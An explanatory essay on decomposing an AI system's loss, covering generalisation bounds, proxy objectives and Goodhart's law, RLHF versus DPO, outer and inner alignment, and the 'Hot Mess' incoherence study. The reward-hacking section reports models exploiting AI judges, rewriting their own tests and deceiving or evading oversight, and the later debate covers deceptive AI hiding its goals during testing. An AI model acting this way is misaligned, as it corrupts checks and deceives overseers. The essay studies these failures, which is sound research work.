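The largest term in an upper bound may not correspond to the largest source of loss, because a worst-case bound must hold for every problem that meets its assumptions, including problems much harder than the one being studied.

Two valid bounds can rank the loss terms of the same system differently. Bottou and Bousquet give a general bound on estimation error proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of examples, but say it is too pessimistic in many important cases. With stronger assumptions, they get $(d/n)\ln(n/d)$. For 1,000 parameters and a million examples, the bounds are 0.032 and 0.007, ignoring constant factors. If the optimizer stops within 0.01 of the lowest empirical risk, estimation error looks like the main problem under the general bound, but optimization error does under the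 sharper one. A developer using the general bound would therefore collect more data, while one using the sharper bound would train the same system longer. The system's actual optimization error might even be negative.

The general bound is useless for large neural networks. With a billion parameters and a million examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 32, even when the loss can't exceed 1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that this kind of theory suggests, but doesn't prove, that learning should be impossible for some architectures in use. An engineer who relied on such bounds would blame almost every failure of a large network on a lack of data.

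A bound can also get worse when a system gets better data. The bound that Xu and colleagues prove depends mainly on the hospital with the fewest patient records. In one of their simulations, three sources supply 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 records. Increasing the largest to 50,000 would make the bound slightly worse, because the size of the largest source appears in a logarithm that accounts for the chance of error. Yet the extra records would probably help the learned policy, or at least not harm it.

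The bounds still help in designing algorithms because they show which quantities a guarantee depends on and how quickly it improves. But ranking the causes of one system's failure requires estimates of that system's own rungs, such as its score on new cases after longer training on the same data.

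## Loss from pursuing the wrong objective

More data, larger models and longer training help an agent score better on its training objective. If that objective differs from the one its designers care about, these improvements can leave the real loss unchanged or make it worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A's prediction loss is 0.01 lower than model B's in the 99.9% of scenes that are routine, but 5 higher in the 0.1% that contain a hazard. Model A's average loss is about 0.005 lower, so it looks like the better driver, although it is far more dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this kind of failure can persist even with no estimation or optimization error.

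### The proxy identity

Let $U(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the true objective and $P(\pi)$ its value under the proxy, the measurable objective that training uses instead. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true value, $\pi_P$ the policy with the highest proxy value, and $\pi$ the agent's policy. Telescoping from $U(\pi^*)$ to $U(\pi)$ through three proxy values gives

$$U(\pi^*)-U(\pi)=\underbrace{U(\pi^*)-P(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating}}+\underbrace{P(\pi^*)-P(\pi_P)}_{\text{proxy margin}}+\underbrace{P(\pi_P)-P(\pi)}_{\text{optimization shortfall}}+\underbrace{P(\pi)-U(\pi)}_{\text{overrating}}.$$

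- *Underrating* is how far the proxy value of the truly best policy falls below its true value. It can have either sign.
- The *proxy margin* compares the proxy values of the truly best policy and the proxy's own optimum. It is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy value than $\pi_P$.
- The *optimization shortfall* is how far the agent falls short of the highest proxy value. It is never negative.
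- *Overrating* is how far the proxy value of the agent's policy exceeds its true value. It can have either sign.

The two fixed signs require $\pi^*$, $\pi_P$ and $\pi$ to come from the same set of policies. The total is then nonnegative too.

Suppose an agent chooses among three options. Option a has a true value of 10 and a proxy value of 8, option b has 7 and 6, and option c has 1 and 9.

| Agent's choice | Underrating | Proxy margin | Optimization shortfall | Overrating | Total loss |
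|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| c | 2 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

An imperfect optimizer that picks b loses 3, and its optimization shortfall is also 3. Although the two numbers are equal, removing the shortfall triples the total loss, because a perfect proxy optimizer picks c and loses 9. The agent's policy appears in both of the last two terms, so changing one usually changes the other.

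The identity has the same structure as the one Jin and colleagues use for offline learning, with the proxy in place of the agent's estimates. Overrating corresponds to spurious correlation, underrating to intrinsic uncertainty, and the two middle terms add up to what they call optimization error. More data would correct an unlucky estimate, but more data about the same proxy would not bring it closer to the true objective.

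Adding a constant to the proxy changes underrating and overrating but not their sum. Adding 100 to every proxy value in the example changes no decision, but for the agent that picks b, underrating becomes −98 and overrating 99. Only the sum is meaningful, and it equals the proxy's error on the agent's policy minus its error on the best policy, which is 1 for option b and 10 for option c. If the proxy is within $\epsilon$ of the true objective for every policy, this sum is at most $2\epsilon$, so an agent that optimizes the proxy perfectly loses at most $2\epsilon$. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may choose the policies on which the error is large.

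### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. The usual modern wording is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the identity, this means that overrating grows as the optimization shortfall shrinks, though the identity doesn't require this. If option c had a proxy value of 7 instead of 9, a perfect proxy optimizer would pick a and lose nothing, so an agent that picks b could eliminate its entire loss by optimizing the proxy better.

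Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration for language models in 2022. They used a large reward model (a network that scores responses) as a stand-in for the true objective, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized a language model harder against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

This can happen even with a proxy that looks good. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a small example in which the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that raters happen to like. The model can give three responses to a prompt.

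| Response | Frequency before training | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. RLHF then multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The number $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimization. Gans proves that as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model always gives response 3, and true acceptance falls from 0.743 to 0.4. Calculating some values in between gives the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed:

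| $\lambda$ | Average reward | True acceptance | Optimization shortfall | Overrating | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.088 | −0.191 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.046 | −0.230 | 0.076 |
| 0.02 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.018 | −0.228 | 0.050 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 0.006 | 0.079 | 0.345 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |

Underrating is 0.28 and the proxy margin is −0.02 in every row. Training at first moves probability from response 2 to response 1, which is a real improvement. Response 3 becomes the most likely response only under strong optimization, because its reward is just 0.02 higher than response 1's. Once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one, but a developer who tracks only the average reward sees steady progress.

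Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward has the same problem. With 100 samples from the untrained model, there is an 87% chance that response 3 appears at least once and therefore wins. Gans nevertheless argues for selecting among a general model's outputs when the objective may change after training. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. A model trained hard on a weighting of 60% helpfulness and 40% safety always gives the first response. If the weighting later reverses, the first response scores 0.66 overall and the second scores 0.74. A system that selects after generating responses can switch to the second if its scores are accurate.

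Rewards that don't come from people have gaps too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence on models that learn to score well without doing what the designers intended. When an AI judge supplies the reward, the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's biases. Automatic checks of mathematics or code are more objective, but a check of only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with made-up reasoning as much as sound reasoning. An agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them. The survey also cites evidence that models that learn such shortcuts on one task can deceive people or evade oversight elsewhere. A loss measured only on the training task would not include that harm.

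### Errors in a learned reward

The bound that Li and colleagues prove for RLHF assumes access to the true rewards. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) drop this assumption and also account for how developers calculate the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each sampled response, developers divide the trained model's probability of producing it by the reference model's, then take the logarithm. They often clip this logarithm to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ so that a few extreme samples don't dominate the penalty.

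Let $\hat J$ be the score that developers measure on a sample of prompts and responses, and $J^\star$ the model's score with the true reward and the exact penalty. Between them are $J^{\phi,\tau}$, the average score over all prompts and responses with the learned reward and the clipped penalty, and $J^\phi$, the same without clipping. Then

$$\hat J-J^\star=\underbrace{\hat J-J^{\phi,\tau}}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{J^{\phi,\tau}-J^{\phi}}_{\text{KL clipping}}+\underbrace{J^{\phi}-J^\star}_{\text{reward shift}}.$$

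For example, if the four scores are 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.60, the measured score is too high by 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.20. Tang and colleagues bound the absolute value of each part, so their result is an upper bound. It compares two scores of the same policy, so it covers overrating but not the whole suboptimality gap, since a model with an accurate score can still be far from the best policy.

The sampling error depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of responses to each. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and $\tau$ is 5. For a policy chosen before the prompts are drawn, the bound on this error at 95% confidence is 0.14 with 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, and 0.09 with 4,000 prompts and one response to each. Raising $\tau$ to 20 increases the first bound to 0.35. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the sampling error but distorts the penalty,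 and more data does not remove that distortion.

Reward shift arises because developers train the reward model on responses from earlier models, while the new model may produce very different ones. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one rare type, which makes up one in 10,000 of its training examples and which it scores 0.5 too high. Its root-mean-square error on the training data is only 0.005, but if a policy always gives the rare response, the reward model overstates its reward by 0.5. The bound multiplies the training error by a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the policy's responses depart from the training data. The coefficient is 100 for this policy, so the bound is exactly 0.5. If the policy gives responses that the training data could never contain, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless.

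### With and without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The change in a response's log-probability acts as an implicit reward, so DPO can still optimize the wrong objective.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with RLHF when the models cannot represent what they need to. They measure performance by the true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, they prove the following:

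| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the optimal policy | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may not |
| Language model cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Either method can do better |

When the reward model is exact, the proxy equals the true objective, and RLHF only has to find the best policy that the language model can represent. DPO looks for the policy that best explains people's comparisons. If no available policy explains them all, the one that explains them best may not have the highest value. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current model's own responses, doesn't always close this gap. When the reward model is inadequate but the language model is adequate, RLHF loses information by fitting a separate reward model, a step that DPO skips.

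Shi and colleagues argue that the language model has the harder task, because a policy has to judge the possible continuations at every word, while a reward model only has to score a complete response. With limited data, this can favour RLHF even when both models could represent the right answer. In a task with two-word responses where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, they prove that the error of the learned reward is of order $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. The smaller error requires an estimator that searches for the few relevant features and may be too slow in practice. A faster estimator has a weaker guarantee, which is no better than DPO's error at the large sample sizes for which they prove a lower bound on that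 error.

The researchers tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, an old language model with 774 million parameters, using an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the exact reward and they froze half of the language model's layers. Online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead, and also when they restricted both models. They also trained reward models and DPO models on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and the reward models did better when data were scarce. These experiments are small, but they count against any general claim that removing the reward model removes the error in the reward.

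### Testing against new requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with many specific requirements, each with its own measure of loss, set of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. For the self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary driving and another might limit collisions in hazardous scenes. Once the car meets the requirement for ordinary driving, further improvement there doesn't count, so it can't compensate for hitting pedestrians.

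Developers can hold back some requirements during training and test the system on them, much as they hold back examples to test a predictor. The *misalignment gap* is the average violation over all requirements minus the average violation over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also meets its training requirements, since a system that violates every requirement equally has a gap of zero.

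With losses between 0 and 1 and violations squared, the simplest method of running these tests needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A more efficient method needs fewer examples, but both assume that the new requirements are a random sample from a collection that represents what people want. If nobody thought to include a certain kind of harm in that collection, passing the test is no evidence that the system avoids it. Proving a precisely stated theorem is a rare exception, because a sound proof checker tests exactly what the designer wants.

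### Motivation and competence

The proxy identity separates choosing an objective from pursuing it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, divides the problem differently. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned if the assistant believed that the person wanted apples. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name *intent alignment*.

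Christiano keeps the definition narrow because the problems it leaves out, such as mistakes about what the operator wants, seem much less urgent and probably need very different techniques. An assistant that is trying to help also has a reason to find out about its own mistakes, for example by asking whether the operator wants apples or oranges when the choice matters enough. This argument is weaker for mistakes that can't be undone, such as accidentally building an unaligned AI, which is on Christiano's own list of errors an aligned AI might make.

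The proxy identity can't distinguish motivation from competence. Suppose oranges are worth 10 to the operator and apples 4, but an assistant trying to help thinks apples are worth 9 and oranges 5. It buys apples, and with its valuations as the proxy, the loss is 6 = 5 − 4 + 0 + 5. A second assistant that doesn't care about the operator, and itself values apples at 9 and oranges at 5, has the same four terms. If somebody tells both assistants that the operator prefers oranges, the first switches to oranges and loses nothing, while the second still buys apples and loses 6. Motivation, in this sense, concerns how an agent's objective would respond to information, so no decomposition of a single decision can measure it.

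In the discussion that followed the essay, one critic objected that motivation and competence don't separate cleanly. A perfect imitation of a well-meaning person would solve the motivation problem, but there is no obvious way to make the imitation more capable while keeping its motives. If the designers give it access to a far more intelligent question-answering system, it might carelessly ask a question that leads that system to pursue a harmful goal. This seems like a failure of competence, because the imitation never meant any harm, but also like a failure of motivation, because the combined system is no longer trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano replied that the combination is unaligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions, which would make alignment depend on the situation as well as on the system.

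Another critic described a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour but makes bad assumptions about how people behave. It may pursue something nobody wants, and it is unclear when a mistake about what people want becomes a different objective. The apple example partly resolves this, because a system that would correct itself when told the truth differs from one that would not. But a system whose assumptions lead it to misread every correction would behave like the indifferent assistant.

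The critic who described the imitation preferred to divide the problem into defining a good objective and optimizing it, because a good definition could be given to ever more powerful optimizers. This division matches the rungs of the identity, and each part has a clear numerical meaning. But the parts aren't independent in practice either. In the example from Gans, the same reward is helpful at $\lambda=0.02$ and harmful at $\lambda=0.005$, so whether a definition is good enough depends on how hard the system will optimize it. Only a definition that is accurate for every available policy would be safe to give to any optimizer. Christiano also doubted that the AI systems people are likely to build will fit this framework.

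### Outer and inner alignment

Another common division is between outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* means finding a training objective for which a model that optimizes it would be desirable. *Inner alignment* means getting training to produce a model that optimizes that objective. A model could fail at inner alignment by learning a different goal that happened to earn high rewards during training.

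Outer alignment concerns the difference between $U$ and $P$, and inner alignment resembles the optimization shortfall. But the shortfall doesn't distinguish a model that optimizes the proxy poorly from one that optimizes a different goal well. In the example with three options, an agent that picks b might be a weak optimizer of the proxy or a perfect optimizer of a learned goal that values b most. Either way, the loss is 2 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With greater capability, the weak optimizer would eventually pick c and lose 9, while the other agent would still pick b. Predicting the effect of greater capability therefore requires knowing what the agent is optimizing, which can't be determined from the loss terms alone.

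Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues against the whole approach in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner criticizes the plan of writing an objective that captures what the designers want, training the AI system on it, and making the system care only about that objective. Suppose the designers want diamonds and build a procedure that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. A system that cares only about high estimates, not diamonds, will look for plans that fool the procedure. Turner is 95% confident that any such procedure can be fooled by inputs unrelated to its purpose. The designers would have to make the procedure robust against a highly intelligent system that they had built to search for its errors.

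Turner sees a training objective as a tool that shapes how a network makes decisions. It need not describe the finished product, just as a chisel need not look like the statue. Turner thinks designers should aim for a system that cares about diamonds directly. Turner also quotes Christiano as doubting that anyone can look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner alignment. Christiano uses the terms mainly for a particular two-step strategy.

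Solving both halves of the plan exactly is enough to eliminate the loss, but the first row of the three-option table supports Turner's claim that success requires neither. The agent that picks a has a flawed training objective and fails to maximize it, yet its loss is 2 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Making this agent a better optimizer of its training objective would do harm. Maier and colleagues also argue that trained systems almost never maximize their training objective exactly.

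Defenders of the division can reply that it still classifies failures, because the training objective either rated a trained system's bad behaviour highly or did not, and the two cases need different repairs. The identity also supports this reply, since it holds for any training objective, including one that nobody intended as a statement of goals. But the identity doesn't show that designers can reliably produce an agent that ignores the flaws in its training signal. Turner's main evidence is that people develop values such as enjoying other people's company without caring only about the reward signals in their brains. Human learning differs from AI training in many ways, so this shows that such an outcome is possible in people, but not that designers know how to produce it in AI systems.

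## Systematic error and random error

An agent that competently pursues the wrong objective tends to make the same mistake every time. Other agents succeed on one attempt and fail on the next attempt at the same task. The *bias-variance decomposition* separates these two patterns by splitting average loss into bias, the error of the agent's average output, and variance, the spread of its outputs around that average.

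### Splitting squared error

Suppose the right output is 10, and an agent that attempts the task four times gives 7, 9, 8 and 8. The squared errors are 9, 1, 4 and 4, which average 4.5. The average output is 8, so the squared bias is (8 − 10)² = 4. The outputs differ from 8 by −1, 1, 0 and 0, so the variance is 0.5. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average squared error, 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.

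In general, let $y$ be the target, $f$ the agent's random output and $\bar f$ its average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

This follows from writing $f-y$ as $(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$, squaring it, and taking the average. The cross term is $2(\bar f-y)$ times the average of $f-\bar f$, which is zero. If the target varies at random, its variation adds a third term, which no agent can remove.

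The identity splits a suboptimality gap when the objective falls quadratically from its optimum. If an output $f$ is worth $100-(f-10)^2$, the best possible value is 100, the agent's expected value is 95.5, and the gap of 4.5 consists of 4 from bias and 0.5 from variance. Many smooth objectives are roughly quadratic near their optimum, so the split is often a fair approximation when errors are small.

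Under other objectives, variance can add no loss or even reduce it. If the agent loses one point per unit of distance from 10, its four outputs lose 2 points on average, the same as always giving 8. If an output passes only when it is at least 9, this agent passes a quarter of the time, while an agent that always gives 8 never passes. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the only losses that split cleanly into bias and variance are the Bregman divergences, which include squared error, and versions of them with rescaled variables. This excludes absolute distance and right-or-wrong scoring.

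The split also depends on what the analyst treats as random. Statisticians usually imagine retraining the model on a new sample. For the fully trained kiosk forecaster, this gives a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 36, which match its approximation and estimation errors. When training starts at 30 and stops halfway, the forecasts are 43 or 37, which lowers the variance to 9 but raises the squared bias, averaged over warm and cold days, to 200. The excess risk of 209 is 200 + 9 in this split and 100 + 36 + 73 in Bottou and Bousquet's.

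### Splitting a loss on probabilities

When a model gives probabilities for several answers, researchers often use the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln f[c^*]$ if the model gives the correct answer $c^*$ a probability of $f[c^*]$. This loss also splits cleanly, but the ordinary average has to give way to a *central prediction*. For probabilities, the central prediction is the geometric average of the model's outputs, rescaled to sum to one:

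$$\bar f[c]=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln f[c]]\big),\qquad Z=\sum_c \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln f[c]]\big).$$

The decomposition is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[c^*]\big]=\underbrace{-\ln \bar f[c^*]}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p[c]\ln(p[c]/q[c])$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Substituting the definition of $\bar f$ shows that the variance equals $-\ln Z$ and the bias equals the average loss plus $\ln Z$, so the two add up to the average loss. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) derives the same pattern for the whole family.

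Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in half its samples and 0.5 in the other half. The losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The central prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 0.75, so the bias is −ln 0.75 = 0.29 and the variance is 0.11. As *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) points out, averaging the log-probabilities of several models yields a loss equal to their average loss minus the variance term. Here that would reduce the loss from 0.40 to 0.29.

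### Measuring inconsistent failures

Many worries about advanced AI depend on the assumption that a highly intelligent system would pursue its goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption, noting that humans are intelligent but often inconsistent and self-undermining, or "a hot mess". Sohl-Dickstein also ran a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

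Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of AI systems. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i},$$

where the sums run over questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its central prediction is correct and all its error comes from variation. For the outputs 7, 9, 8 and 8, it is 0.5/4.5 = 0.11.

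The researchers kept each model fixed and drew at least 30 samples per question. On the multiple-choice tests, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three samples with each set. They studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which were current when they did the research in summer 2025.

| Task | What they compared | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge) | Chosen answers, or probabilities for each answer | The correct answer |
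| SWE-bench (fixing problems in real software) | Which unit tests the agent's code passed | Passing every test |
| Model-Written Evals (questions about, for example, self-preservation) | Chosen answers | The answer labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimizer | Where the model's steps ended | The minimum of a function |

On SWE-bench, a test that the agent passes in a fraction $p$ of runs has an error of $1-p$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. For a single test, error-incoherence (the variance divided by the error) therefore equals the pass rate. If the agent passes one test in 24 of 30 runs and never passes another, the errors are 0.2 = 0.04 + 0.16 and 1 = 1 + 0, and the combined ratio is 0.16/1.2 = 0.13. This is the average pass rate of the test behind a randomly chosen failure, so it indicates how often another attempt would have passed the same test.

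### Reasoning length

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them or, on SWE-bench, by how many actions the models took. Error-incoherence rose with length for all models and tasks they measured, though at different rates. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short tasks and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. In an extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched in almost every sample between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

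Length is confounded with difficulty, because models reason longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong. To control for difficulty, the samples for each question were also split at their median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although its average accuracy was similar. This doesn't show that extra reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer when it is already unsure. A question may also have one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can support.

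Deliberately increasing the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of difficulty, since a larger budget doesn't reproduce the increase in error-incoherence.

### Model size and the synthetic optimizer

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy MMLU questions and a larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones. Variance's share of error on the hardest questions also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted this share, called error-incoherence, better than model size did.

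Hägele and colleagues then trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves a point towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. They ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

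This inference is doubtful because the models always produced their most likely output, so the variance came from the different starting points rather than from chance. Suppose a model starts once at +5 and once at −5, and both times stops one unit short of the minimum at 0. It ends at +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the whole error counts as variance even though the model made the same mistake both times. A small model may also have a large bias because it can't follow the steps, rather than because it follows them towards another goal.

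### Averaging over attempts

Averaging several independent attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If the agent that gives 7, 9, 8 and 8 averages four independent attempts drawn from that distribution, its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and its expected loss from 4.5 to 4.125. Averaging more attempts would bring the loss closer to 4 but never below it, because the squared bias is 4.

Hägele and colleagues tested this by drawing 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaging their probabilities in groups of up to 32. Measured by squared error, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. An agent that has deleted a file or sent a message usually can't average that action with others, so averaging works best when the system can try several answers before anyone acts on one.

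### Where the bias comes from

A large bias doesn't show that the training objective was wrong. Hägele and colleagues write it as a sum of two deviations,

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The bias is the sum of two deviations: that of the model's average behaviour from the training objective, and that of the training objective from the intended one. If the intended output is 10, the training objective favours 9 and the average output is 8, then the bias is (8 − 9) + (9 − 10) = −2.

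The squares don't add up in the same way, because 2² = 1² + 1² + 2, where the last 2 is a cross term. The deviations can also offset each other. If the training objective favours 13, the bias of −2 is the sum of −5 from the model's failure to match its objective and +3 from the error in the objective. Training the model to match its objective exactly would then raise the squared bias from 4 to 9. Optimizing a bad proxy more effectively can make results worse for the same reason.

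Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They expect most of the error in capable models to come from deviations from the intended objective when the training objective is poor. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often models fail by exploiting a flawed reward.

### Objections and replies

Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10. Total error falls from 0.60 to 0.20, but error-incoherence rises from 33% to 50%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is variance, and the critic asks why that should be reassuring about its goals. A broken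 model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, replied on LessWrong that the first model would be in a much better position, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model and said that the ratio describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. This defence of the measure is coherent, but a system with very few measured errors could still do something harmful that the tests never covered.

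The critique also says that the paper's summary emphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings, the survey and the synthetic optimizer, showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. Neither setting is strong evidence about large language models, for which the relationship was mixed.

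The critic also argued that the paper assumes away a deceptive AI that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an unintended outcome. That is true once the system acts on its goals, but if it behaves well during testing, researchers can measure only its ordinary mistakes, which may be mostly variance.

Much of the argument was about the word "incoherence", which usually suggests confused reasoning or conflicting goals. A model that solves a problem in 29 of 30 attempts is not incoherent in that sense, although its one failure is inconsistent with its usual behaviour. In the discussion below the critique, a member of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

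Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologized for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily. Hägele and colleagues revised the post to use "error incoherence". They changed a heading that said scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" to say that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent. They also now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original called them evidence.

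### Re-measuring the same answers

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) showed why the ratio tends to rise with accuracy. It analyzes the experiments on open-weight models of different sizes, in which each sample was a single letter. Such a sample gives one answer a probability of 1 and the others 0. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, Hägele and colleagues replaced the zeros with about $10^{-12}$. A wrong answer then has a loss of $L\approx 27.6$, and a right answer almost zero.

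Let $p_g$ be the fraction of samples that give the correct answer and $p_m$ the fraction that give the model's most common answer. The average loss is about $(1-p_g)L$. The geometric average punishes near-zero probabilities so heavily that the central prediction puts almost all its weight on the most common answer, unless there is a near-tie. This gives

$$\text{bias}\approx(p_m-p_g)L,\qquad \text{variance}\approx(1-p_m)L,\qquad \text{ratio}\approx\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}.$$

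When the most common answer is correct, $p_m=p_g$, so the bias disappears and the ratio is about 1 however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for nine attempts at a question with three possible answers:

| Answers in nine attempts | $p_g$ | $p_m$ | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 8/9 | 8/9 | 1.000 |
| One correct, eight giving the same wrong answer | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0.125 |
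| Four correct, three giving one wrong answer and two the other | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0.997 |
| Three for each answer | 3/9 | 3/9 | 0.940 |

The first two models are equally consistent, but one scores eight times as high as the other. In the second row, the formula gives (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125.

The same problem affects a whole test, where the ratio is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model gives the same wrong answer every time on five of ten questions and is right 80% of the time on the other five. Its ratio is 1/6 = 0.17. A stronger model gives the same wrong answer every time on one question and is right 90% of the time on the other nine, so its ratio is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. The stronger model's ratio is nearly three times as high, although it differs from its most common answer in only 9% of samples, compared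 with 10% for the weaker model.

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are more evenly spread
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the most common answer
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on the whole of GPQA and on its hardest fifth.

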